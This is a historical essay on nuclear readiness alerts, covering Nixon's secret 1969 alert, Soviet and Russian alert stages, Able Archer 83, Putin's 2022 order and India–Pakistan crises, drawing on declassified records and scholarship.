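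By mid-1969 the Vietnam peace talks in Paris had stalled. Suri writes in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that the North Vietnamese said they would sit there "until the chairs rot." Nixon believed the Soviet Union supplied 85 percent of their weapons and could therefore make them compromise. He had already tried one bluff that spring, when the navy practiced laying mines in the Philippines so that North Vietnam would expect it to mine the port of Haiphong. In July he warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that without a settlement by November 1, he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force".

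His staff drew up plans for those measures, a bombing and mining campaign called Duck Hook. One paper from September included options for using nuclear weapons on mountain passes into Laos and on railroads to China. But Nixon worried about the large antiwar demonstrations due in October and November, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird doubted that such attacks would be decisive. Nixon called off the campaign and ordered the alert instead, according to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023). He had set a deadline that he no longer planned to enforce, and the alert was a way to maintain the threat.

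### An order with six conditions

Nixon spoke to Laird on the evening of October 6. The next day the Pentagon sent over a summary of an East Coast air defense exercise that it had already approved, as Haig recounted in *Memorandum From the Senior Military Assistant, National Security Council Staff (Haig)*. Alexander Haig, who was then Kissinger's military assistant, told the Pentagon that this would not do and gave it six conditions. The measures had to:

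- be unusual and significant, and noticeable to the Soviets
- not threaten the Soviets
- cost little extra
- not need the agreement of allies
- not harm essential missions
- stand little chance of becoming public

These conditions fit badly with the madman theory. Nixon wanted Moscow to worry that he might get out of control, but the officers he relied on to create that worry had instructions to stay within budget and avoid threatening anyone.

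The Pentagon responded with seven possible measures and a frank list of their advantages and drawbacks, which Haig passed to Kissinger. Nixon approved five of the measures on October 9.

| Measure | Main attraction | Main drawback | Approved on October 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio silence | Cheap, easy to detect and puzzling | Soviet reconnaissance might find nothing to go with it | Yes |
| Grounding combat aircraft | Soviets would notice in about a day | Disrupts training if it lasts more than several days | Yes |
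| Following Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam | Ships' crews would report it promptly | Collisions, or Soviet protests | Yes |
| More reconnaissance flights around the Soviet Union | Soviets would take it very seriously | They might shoot an aircraft down | No |
| More bombers and tankers on ground alert | Significant, especially with nuclear weapons loaded | Tires crews within weeks | Yes |
| Scattering nuclear-armed bombers to other military bases | Highly significant to the Soviets | Might alarm the public | Yes |
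| Sending missile submarines out of port | Soviet spotters on shore would see them leave | Sailors' families would talk, and repairs would slip | No |

The Pentagon's planners warned that the first two measures might look like a "sham" unless the United States also took steps such as recalling people from leave or dispersing its aircraft. But the Pentagon at first held back two of the five measures, including dispersal, because of their cost and wider implications.

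### Eighteen days of signals

The Pentagon called the operation the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. SAC had let some of its bombers lapse from alert duty. At 8 a.m. on October 13, it stopped its training flights and began putting as many of those bombers as it could back on alert. Other commands joined two days later, so that Soviet observers would see readiness build. Several had orders to reach the highest state of readiness "consistent with no change in DEFCON". In the Mediterranean, the Sixth Fleet restricted its radio and radar emissions to give the impression of unusual activity.

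According to the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), the grounding would continue until American intelligence found that the Soviets had noticed the increased readiness, or until October 25 at the latest. The Pentagon set up a special intelligence watch for signs that they had noticed. Officials normally end an alert when they think the danger has passed, but this alert was not a response to any danger. The plan had no test for whether the Soviets understood what they noticed. A Soviet analyst could easily have seen that the B-52s had stopped flying without connecting it to the talks in Paris.

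The alert also conflicted with High Heels, an annual exercise due to start on October 14, in which commanders around the world rehearsed the procedures for nuclear war. A Defense Intelligence Agency official worried that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons just as they saw real ship movements, radio silence and grounded aircraft. The official wrote that this "could cause a hazardous situation". Laird wanted to postpone the alert. Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

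Keeping the alert secret was also awkward. General Andrew Goodpaster, who commanded American forces in Europe, predicted that NATO allies would ask who had ordered the measures and why. Haig suggested telling them that the measures were part of High Heels. When reporters began asking questions on October 14, Laird and Kissinger agreed to reply that the government did not discuss readiness tests. Kissinger wanted to wait a day before saying even that, to avoid getting "the peaceniks worked up".

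On October 17 the White House approved a second round of measures, running to October 30. According to the *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969), the chairman, General Earle Wheeler, had assembled it from commanders' suggestions, and the signals would grow in intensity. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, although Nixon had not approved that measure the week before. It also moved ships in the Atlantic, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. On October 20 the destroyer *Orleck* shadowed a Soviet merchant ship, the *Svirsk*, and a small drone helicopter filmed the Soviet crew noticing the surveillance.

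SAC had resumed flying on October 18 and grounded its bombers again on October 25. In the most dangerous part of the alert, Operation Giant Lance, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew in an orbit over eastern Alaska from October 27 to 30. SAC had stopped such flights after the crash in Greenland the year before. Crews also loaded nuclear weapons onto other bombers and got them ready to fly. SAC left its land-based missiles out of the test because it could not easily use them for a show of force.

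### Vietnam or China?

Most of the evidence from 1969 suggests that Nixon ordered the alert because of Vietnam. The instructions Wheeler received called for a demonstration that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969," which was Nixon's deadline for Hanoi. Haig wanted the measures finished early enough for Nixon to find out whether the signals had worked before he gave a major speech on November 3. On October 17, Kissinger told H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, that he had "signal-type activity" under way around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam, according to Haldeman's diary, which Burr and Kimball (2002) cite in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*. Sagan and Suri (2003) also conclude in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon was trying to end the war.

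The other explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Kissinger did not mention the alert directly in his memoirs, but he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to these threats. Nixon told *Time* magazine in 1985 that he had needed to let the Soviets know he would not tolerate such an attack.

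State Department historians went through the classified record and found "no definitive explanation," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The documents don't settle the question, but the case that the alert was meant to protect China is weaker than the case that it was a bluff over Vietnam. The China explanation relies heavily on what Nixon and Kissinger said years later, when protecting China would have sounded better than a failed bluff, and it doesn't explain why the navy followed ships bound for Haiphong. Nixon may have had both aims. If historians with access to secret American files cannot settle what the signal meant, Soviet analysts in 1969 had little chance of working it out from ship movements and missing training flights.

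### What Moscow noticed

Soviet forces noticed parts of the alert. On October 22 Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had spotted the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended leaving the ships there, presumably so that the Soviets would keep noticing them. The day before, two Soviet missile ships bound for Egypt had turned around in the Red Sea. Somalia's president had been assassinated on October 15, and a coup followed on October 21. The CIA thought the Soviet ships were reacting at least partly to the American ones, but in the context of the crisis in Somalia rather than a worldwide alert.

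The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), written on October 27, covers the first two weeks of the alert, before most of the Giant Lance flights. CIA analysts found only one Soviet or Chinese military action that seemed clearly related to the alert, and censors have removed its description. Even that action might have been a response to the High Heels exercise, to a separate exercise in the Aegean or to tensions in the Middle East. The analysts saw no general alert in the Soviet Union, no sign of "acute concern" and no mention of the American measures in Soviet diplomacy or news media.

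China did go on alert that October. The CIA could not tell whether it was reacting to the Soviet Union, the United States or both. Chinese leaders feared a Soviet attack around October 20, when border talks opened, so they would probably have gone on alert without the American one. If Nixon was trying to protect China, any fear his alert added there would have worked against his purpose.

Kissinger had modest hopes for the alert. On October 20 he told New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, that something they had discussed had a 30 percent chance, and 80 minutes later he told another friend that "something we are doing" had a 10 percent chance. State Department historians think he meant the alert both times. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had asked to see Nixon, and Kissinger hoped this was the "big break" on Vietnam. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear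 Alert Amid Vietnam War*, Dobrynin showed no knowledge of the alert when he met an American official soon afterwards.

By 2015, Burr and Kimball had found no Soviet evidence that Moscow's leaders knew of the alert. They are certain that it changed neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor North Vietnam's position at the Paris talks. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister at the time, later said that the Americans put forces on alert so often that it was hard to know what an alert meant. The Soviets may have missed the alert, recognized it as a bluff or been unable to change Hanoi's position, and a bigger alert would have helped only in the first case.

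If the 1969 alert was about Vietnam, it is easier to judge than those of 1962 and 1973, because Nixon wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam for concessions and Moscow did not do so. If the alert was meant to deter a Soviet attack on China, the warning paradox applies again, since no attack came and we cannot tell whether the alert prevented one.

### What happened to the president's orders

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri found that military commanders and officials resisted some of Nixon's orders, ignored or manipulated others, and often carried them out only in part. They carried out some orders more vigorously than others, in ways that suited their own organizations. Sagan and Suri describe the alert as "loosely coupled" to the president's orders.

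Some of the resistance was sensible. Laird had good reason to want the alert kept separate from a nuclear war exercise, and Admiral John McCain, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, advised against more reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union partly because of the risk to the aircraft. But commanders also had considerable freedom to add to the alert. The seven measures that the Pentagon first offered Nixon did not include flying nuclear-armed bombers. That appeared only in the second round, which drew on ideas Wheeler had requested from the commanders. The White House approved SAC's bomber flights, but Nixon probably had not thought of them himself, though they were the most alarming signal of the operation.

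A president who uses an alert to send a precise message depends on thousands of people to put that message together, and in 1969 those people did not know what it was. SAC's officers guessed that the alert had to do with Vietnam, but nobody told them. A commander who doesn't know an alert's purpose has little basis for deciding what to do except cost, training schedules and what his own forces do well. Nixon could have explained the purpose to more people, but that would have raised the risk of a leak, and he wanted to avoid a public outcry. Secrecy also made the alert less believable, because a country that was really preparing for war would have found it hard to hide the preparations from its own generals and allies.

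Sagan and Suri call the result "the worst of all worlds" because the alert was both ineffective and dangerous. The danger is harder to establish than the failure because the Soviet Union stayed calm, but the officials who ordered the flights over Alaska could not have been sure that it would.

On November 6 Wheeler wrote to Laird that it was difficult to judge the operation's success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". He suggested that next time he, Laird and the senior commanders at least be told the goals.

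## How have the Soviet Union and Russia raised readiness?

For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept its nuclear forces less ready in peacetime than the United States did, because its planners expected to have time to prepare them in a crisis. Soviet crews therefore had more to do in an alert than American crews, which should have given Western intelligence more activity to observe. But the United States learned about much of the best-known Soviet alert, in November 1983, only after it was over.

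### Warheads in storage

The Soviet Union could not have used its first nuclear weapons quickly, because they were stored as components that specialized crews would have had to assemble. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the weapons industry looked after them until 1958, when a new branch of the Defense Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over. The directorate kept the warheads in its own depots, so bombers carried no nuclear weapons and even the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. To arm them, the directorate's staff would have had to take the warheads out of storage, drive them to a meeting point and attach or load them. Only ships routinely carried nuclear weapons.

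In May 1960, the month of Gates's midnight alert, Nikita Khrushchev said publicly that the Soviet Union had "no bombers on duty". The CIA's *Stages of Soviet Military Readiness* (1977), a paper for the National Security Council staff, suggests that this was still true 17 years later. The bombers' missiles were in depots beside the airfields, and their warheads were usually several miles away. CIA analysts thought each base might need four hours to get its first two aircraft ready. In more than 6,000 satellite sightings of open-air missile pads between 1962 and 1970, they had found a missile on the pad at most 2 percent of the time.

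This changed in the second half of the 1960s with missiles in silos. The 12th Main Directorate installed a warhead once the missile was in its silo, then handed the armed missile over to its crew. The CIA did not know how many of these missiles were ready to fire at any moment. A missile whose gyroscopes were off needed 20 to 25 minutes to spin them up.

The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had the technology to keep more of its forces ready and had chosen not to. High readiness was expensive and risky, and Soviet planners expected a period of tension before any war. They also came to accept heavy losses. In the late 1960s, a government commission recommended that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United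 States. A government that considers that much retaliation enough can wait before ordering an alert.

### From constant to full readiness

The CIA's 1977 paper describes three stages of Soviet readiness: constant, increased and full. Two years later the agency obtained a draft Warsaw Pact order that added a fourth, "military threat", between increased and full. The table is based on the CIA's translation, *Draft Directive on the Combat Readiness of the Troops and Naval Forces* (1979). The order covered the forces that member states assigned to the alliance, so it is a poor guide to what Soviet long-range missile crews did.

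| Level | What most forces do | What missile and aircraft crews do |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Train as usual, with some units on duty | Keep missiles in storage |
| Increased | Return to garrison and put more staff on duty at command posts | Load missiles onto launchers without warheads, and conventional weapons onto aircraft |
| Military threat | Leave garrison for dispersal areas; the readiest units fill up to wartime strength | Move missile units to their field positions |
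| Full | Complete mobilization | Fuel the missiles and attach warheads when they arrive |

Units were supposed to reach increased readiness "on the pretext of exercises", without declaring an alert, and to keep their radio traffic to the peacetime routine. A Western analyst watching for a burst of radio traffic could have missed the increase in readiness.

The later steps could be quick. Once commanders declared a combat alert, troops at constant readiness had 40 minutes to leave their posts in summer and an hour in winter. CIA analysts thought a large part of the Soviet forces, nuclear and conventional, could reach full readiness within about a day. The CIA (1985) later warned that if the Soviet Union made most of its nuclear preparations in Europe during the tension before a war, NATO might get two or three hours' warning of a nuclear strike at best. Fighting that had already begun would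 largely hide the final preparations.

The CIA believed that only the full Politburo could bring all the armed forces to full readiness, unless the country was under attack or about to be. Field commanders could do the same for their own forces if threatened, but had to report and justify the change immediately. In the missile forces, this authority extended at least as far down as division commanders.

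Soviet doctrine called the tense weeks or hours before a war the "threatening period". A Soviet military dictionary listed civil defense measures and higher military readiness in the West among the grounds for declaring one. An American alert could therefore have been a reason for a Soviet one. The CIA found no sign that the Soviet Union reacted automatically, but it thought Moscow was excellent at detecting changes in American readiness.

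In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centers of the missile forces a false order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one division obeyed. The others recognized the mistake, but their response could also have raised doubts about whether they would obey a real order.

### The preliminary command

According to Podvig, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. Leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch.

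If satellites or radars reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, would set up a secure conference call, which probably had to include the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet version of the American president's "nuclear football". The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch.

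Podvig thinks the General Staff could probably raise the forces' readiness in a crisis before any of this happened, but only the country's top leaders could authorize the preliminary command.

Leaders might have sent the command on evidence that would not have persuaded them to launch. Sending it on a false warning would not have launched any missiles, while waiting during a real attack might have let the first explosions kill them or cut their communications before they could give any order. Podvig writes that the threshold for sending the command was therefore "not prohibitively high". He also thinks it is the most that leaders would have done in the two best-known false alarms, when satellites reported American missiles in September 1983 and a radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. There is no evidence that they sent it either time.

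Besides opening channels, the preliminary command allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch if its officers confirmed nuclear explosions and found that the leaders and the main command post were gone. Unlike a DEFCON order, this is a form of predelegation, or authority given in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed making the reserve post's response automatic during a threatening period, and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig says the system never worked that way.

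A high alert could also change how officers treated a warning. Normally they would look for both satellite and radar data. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes an account of Russian procedure in which satellites might matter less in a crisis and a "missile attack" signal could go out on radar data alone. The tests for identifying a target could then be somewhat stricter, which would offset part of the added risk.

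### What is known about 1962, 1968 and 1973

The Soviet alerts of 1962 are the best documented of the three years because American eavesdroppers followed them. History News Network's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* summarizes an internal account of them by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The first alert began on September 11, a month before the U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba, and lasted ten days. It raised Soviet strategic forces to their highest readiness since the start of the Cold War. Moscow may have been reacting to Kennedy's call for reserves or fearing that the Americans had discovered its plans for Cuba. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed the second reason, because the missiles were still a secret.

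A smaller, precautionary alert followed on October 15. After Kennedy's speech on October 22, Soviet air defenses went on very high alert, but offensive forces stayed below the top stage. The NSA's historian thought this seemed intended to show Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not launch first. NSA's *Reconsideration of the Role of SIGINT* adds that Soviet forces never deployed forward during the alert. The CIA's 1977 paper gives similar dates for the September and late October alerts but does not mention the one on October 15. It dates the end of the last alert to November 21, the day Strategic Air Command left DEFCON 2.

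There is very little evidence about Soviet nuclear forces in 1968. The CIA had reports that some bomber units were on alert during the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but the paper that describes these reports finds no conclusive evidence that Soviet bombers had gone to a higher stage in any crisis. Barrett and colleagues count 1968 as a Soviet alert. Any bomber alert could have been a precaution in case NATO responded to the invasion. Much more is known about the conventional preparations. The East European divisions that took part mobilized within a day or two, but they had had about four months of tension to prepare.

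For 1973 there is even less evidence of anything beyond the alert of the airborne divisions. Barrett and colleagues list no Soviet nuclear alert that year, and the released text of the CIA's paper describes none, though censors have removed much of it. Most likely there was no large nuclear alert, but a small one could easily have escaped notice.

The CIA thought the Soviet Union had generally shown restraint in crises. The Soviets mostly collected more intelligence and switched on additional command systems, and they seldom moved combat forces other than ships. When Nixon mined Haiphong harbor in 1972, for example, four of the five operational cruise-missile submarines near Vladivostok put to sea in about a day. Command systems are harder to watch than ships, because a satellite photograph is unlikely to show that a command post has brought in a night shift.

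### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to a British summary published by the National Security Archive, the 1983 exercise used new message formats and changed how the imaginary forces went on alert. In earlier years they had started at the highest alert stage, but in 1983 messages sent before the exercise moved them up from normal readiness one stage at a time. To anyone listening in, NATO would have sounded as if it was going on alert.

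Soviet, East German, Czechoslovak and Polish units had orders to concentrate on the exercise from November 1, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV*. Under a program called RYAN, Soviet intelligence services were already looking for signs of a surprise attack.

*End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) gives the fullest account of the Soviet alert. On the morning of November 5, Perroots, then intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, read an NSA report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert by the evening of November 2. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment did so, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

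Later reporting about a squadron at Neuruppin was especially worrying. The squadron had asked to leave off a radar-jamming pod because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a set of weapons they had never carried before, the set they would take to war. Perroots does not say whether the weapons in East Germany were nuclear.

Perroots told General Minter that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait because there was "insufficient evidence" for an alert, and Minter did not order one.

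On December 2, three weeks after the exercise, a second NSA report said that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, on the orders of the head of the Soviet air forces, and that its measures included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November. His restraint turned out well, but it depended partly on slow intelligence. Faster reporting might have led to an American alert, which Soviet commanders already on alert would probably have noticed.

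The formal warning system did even worse. Soviet aircraft in the region had secretly stopped flying, the kind of halt in routine training that Grabo thought should worry analysts. But the halt ran into a weekend and then the November 7 holiday, so there was always an innocent explanation. Analysts raised a warning condition only on about November 9, after the aircraft had been on the ground for a week, when photographs showed fully armed fighters on air defense alert at an East German base.

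Perroots remembered Able Archer starting on the morning of November 3, while the British summary dates it November 2 to 11. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, disputes the British dates, citing an Air Force report written soon after the exercise. On Perroots's timeline, the Soviet alert began the evening before Able Archer. If he was right, Soviet commanders were taking a precaution against an exercise they knew was coming, rather than reacting to something alarming they saw during it.

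### Did Moscow expect an attack?

American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. But Perroots's memorandum led to a new investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the board reported "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried by Able Archer. It thought at least some of their forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike, and said the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger."

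The board also noted that Soviet missile submarines and forward-based nuclear aircraft had become readier in those years, and that the army had stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. A February 1984 article from the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's latest exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

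The historian Simon Miles, using archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that there was no near miss in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he calls RYAN "little more than a fledgling research and development project" that year. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the head of East German intelligence in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In June 1983 he told an American visitor that war might come through miscalculation. Miles thinks the Western officials who believed in a near miss were "entirely wrong", even though they had plenty of documents to support their view.

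Both sides may be partly right. There is good evidence that Soviet air units went on alert, and the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* calls their posture "abnormally high". But a marshal can order such an alert as a precaution, so it tells us little about what Andropov expected. Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer whose reports to British intelligence first revealed RYAN, knew nothing about the military alert and never believed an attack was coming. Andropov's two remarks are also limited evidence, since he made them before the exercise.

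The case that the Soviet leadership nearly started a war is therefore weak, but Perroots's worry does not depend on it. Armed Soviet aircraft were on short notice, and an American general was wondering whether to match them. A leader who thinks an attack unlikely may change his mind when the other side starts loading weapons onto its bombers.

The main American evidence is now harder to find. The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in an official history in 2021 but quietly removed it, along with the CIA's reply, in 2025. The National Security Archive has put both back online.

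### Putin's order of February 27, 2022

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin told his defense minister and chief of the General Staff on television to put Russia's deterrence forces into "a special mode of combat service", as translated in DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022). He complained of Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders. *Russia has raised its nuclear alert status* (Don, 2022) reports that his spokesman blamed remarks by the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss. Neither Putin nor his spokesman said that NATO was preparing to attack. Like Nixon's 1969 alert, the order seems to have been mainly an attempt to influence another government, but Putin, unlike Nixon, wanted the public to hear about it.

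The phrase did not match any known Russian alert level, according to Good Authority's *Here’s what high combat alert for Russia’s nuclear forces means*. The next day the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported that command posts of the missile forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and the bomber force had begun working with extra staff, according to The Express Tribune's *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert* (2022). Adding staff is a mild measure that leaders can easily reverse, and it was also one of the first steps in the Warsaw Pact's 1979 order, at the "increased" level.

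In Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces?* (2022), Podvig offered a more serious guess, that Putin had switched the command system from its peacetime state, in which it cannot transmit launch orders, to one in which it can. That sounds very much like the preliminary command. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the order might affect only a select group of people and units.

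Acton listed steps that would be more worrying, including moving short-range warheads out of central storage and sending mobile missiles into the field. Other governments might have been able to detect these steps. The British defense secretary said Britain had detected no significant change in Russia's nuclear posture. But that doesn't rule out Podvig's explanation, because a change inside the command system might not involve moving any missiles or warheads.

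On March 1, Russian submarines began an exercise in the Barents Sea, and Yars mobile missile launchers dispersed into the forests of the Irkutsk region, according to PIR Center's *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022). The dispersal was one of Acton's warning signs, but the units were practicing covert deployment, which they would also do in normal training. The timing could have been deliberate or a coincidence.

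An American defense official called Putin's order "escalatory" and would not say whether the United States had changed its own posture. Podvig urged other countries to call such threats unacceptable and not to answer with nuclear signals. He criticized the French foreign minister for reminding Putin a few days earlier that NATO was a nuclear alliance too.

Russia has since made its written nuclear policy more threatening. A 2020 document already listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible reason for nuclear use. In November 2024, a month before Putin's "constant alert" remark about shorter-range forces, the government added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons to the list of possible reasons.

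Podvig doubts that the new wording has changed how the command system works, because the reasons for waiting until an attack is certain still apply. If Russia started to rely on launch on warning, leaders would have much less time between the preliminary command and a launch order, and a false alarm would be more dangerous.

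## How do India and Pakistan raise readiness in a crisis?

Analysts have long believed that India and Pakistan store most of their nuclear warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, much as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s. If so, an alert in either country would begin with soldiers taking warheads out of storage. American, Indian and Pakistani officials have at times feared that this was happening, but nobody has published firm evidence that either country armed its missiles or aircraft in a crisis.

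### Slow preparation and fast missiles

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan has about 170 warheads. A former director of the complex that develops the country's missiles said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead as three or four parts in different places and assembles it "only at the eleventh hour". Crews would therefore have to bring the parts together before mounting the warhead on a missile or aircraft. The F-16s at Sargodha may have a nuclear role, and their bombs are probably in a depot 10 kilometers from the base. Crews could drive the bombs to the runway, or the aircraft could disperse to bases near other underground stores.

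Missiles could arrive long before crews finished any of this. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile fired at 45 degrees, the most efficient angle, covers a distance R in √(2R/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 meters per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are roughly 700 kilometers apart, so a missile would take a little over six minutes to travel between them. A missile fired from 300 kilometers away would take about four. Even if radar detected the launch immediately, a crew with an unassembled warhead could not get it ready in that time, so both countries depend on strategic warning.

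Each country has a nuclear authority under its prime minister. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) summarizes India's main official description of its system, which dates from January 2003. Only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. A cabinet committee reviews the forces' readiness and the procedures for "various stages of alert and launch". India therefore has formal alert stages, but it has not published what they are or who can order them. It has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, with an exception for major biological or chemical attacks.

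Pakistan has made no such promise. Its prime minister chairs the National Command Authority (NCA), which includes generals and civilian ministers. Under the NCA, a military body called the Strategic Plans Division controls all movements of nuclear forces, so it would probably carry out an alert. In November 2025, Pakistan amended its constitution to put the army chief in charge of all the armed forces. The amendment also created a commander for the nuclear forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister kept his formal role, but the army gained more control over the people who would carry out the NCA's orders.

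### Are the warheads still in storage?

India has been putting some of its missiles, starting with the long-range Agni-V, into sealed canisters that protect them on the road and can serve as launch tubes. The 2021 edition of SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* explained that a missile launched from its canister already has its warhead attached. According to the magazine India's World, an official video of a January 2015 test showed the seal intact until launch. This shows that crews could keep armed missiles in canisters, but not that they do so in peacetime.

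There is less doubt that a submarine on patrol carries its warheads, because its crew cannot surface during a crisis to collect them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and may have begun putting a few on a single submarine for occasional patrols. Clark (2026), in *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine*, reports an estimate of 12 warheads, with "considerable uncertainty". If that is right, about 94 percent of India's warheads were still in storage. The new submarine has eight launch tubes, twice as many as each of the first two.

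CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, complains that the media confuse the normal operation of such submarines with high alert. The objection is fair, because a routine patrol is not an order to prepare for war. But a submarine that carries warheads on routine patrols can skip the most visible step in an alert.

In Pakistan, the main pressure to move warheads early comes from the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometers. Pakistan would presumably use it against Indian troops who had crossed the border. Khalid Kidwai, a former head of the Strategic Plans Division, said that Pakistan expected an Indian attack by eight or nine brigades within two to four days. Nasr warheads would have to reach the launchers in that time to be used against those troops. Kristensen and colleagues list three possible bases for the launchers, but there is no public evidence that Pakistan keeps warheads there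 in peacetime.

### 1986–87 and 1990

In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, and Pakistan moved its armored reserves in response. Neither country is known to have readied a nuclear weapon. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, told an Indian journalist in January 1987 that Pakistan could build a bomb, but the interview was not published until March, after the worst of the crisis had passed.

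In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that during a 1990 crisis over Kashmir, Pakistan had assembled a nuclear weapon, sent a truck convoy from a suspected storage site to an air base, and prepared F-16s to carry nuclear bombs. American diplomats who were serving in the region at the time later said they knew of no such preparations. Hersh's account may describe real intelligence that those diplomats never saw, but without the documents it remains an allegation.

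### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later they fought near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had secretly occupied mountain posts. On July 4, 1999, as India was retaking the posts, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask President Clinton for help.

Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who took notes at the meeting, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had found disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible deployment. In his account, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his military was readying nuclear-armed missiles. Sharif seemed surprised and replied only that India was probably doing the same. He agreed that day to withdraw the troops.

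Pervez Musharraf, the army chief at the time, denied the allegation in his memoir. He wrote that although Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, in 1999 it could not yet deliver one to a target by missile or aircraft. Riedel had no obvious reason to invent the intelligence, but analysts could have misread it. Pakistani crews might have been moving unarmed missiles to keep them safe.

Sharif may also have been partly right about India. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported that India had prepared several missiles for nuclear use and kept warheads ready for mating at short notice. In a more modest account, India's army chief, V. P. Malik, wrote that intelligence showed Pakistan preparing a missile range for possible launches, and that India dispersed some of its own missiles as a precaution.

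At the time, neither country had a public system for deciding when to raise nuclear readiness. Pakistan announced its National Command Authority in February 2000, and India described its own command authority only in 2003. If Riedel's intelligence was correct, the Pakistani army may have started a nuclear alert without telling the prime minister.

### The 2001–02 mobilization

On December 13, 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed Pakistan and militant groups based there, and mobilized nearly 800,000 troops, according to *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026). Pakistan's army had a shorter distance to travel and reached its positions first. The danger peaked again after militants killed 31 people at Kaluchak, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on May 14, 2002. India began pulling its troops back only in October.

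The best-documented nuclear signal came in late May 2002, when Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. The tests showed that the missiles worked, but not that crews had armed any others. India's defense minister, George Fernandes, had said in December 2001 that Indian missiles were in position. He did not say that they carried nuclear warheads, and India's short-range missiles at the time could also carry conventional ones.

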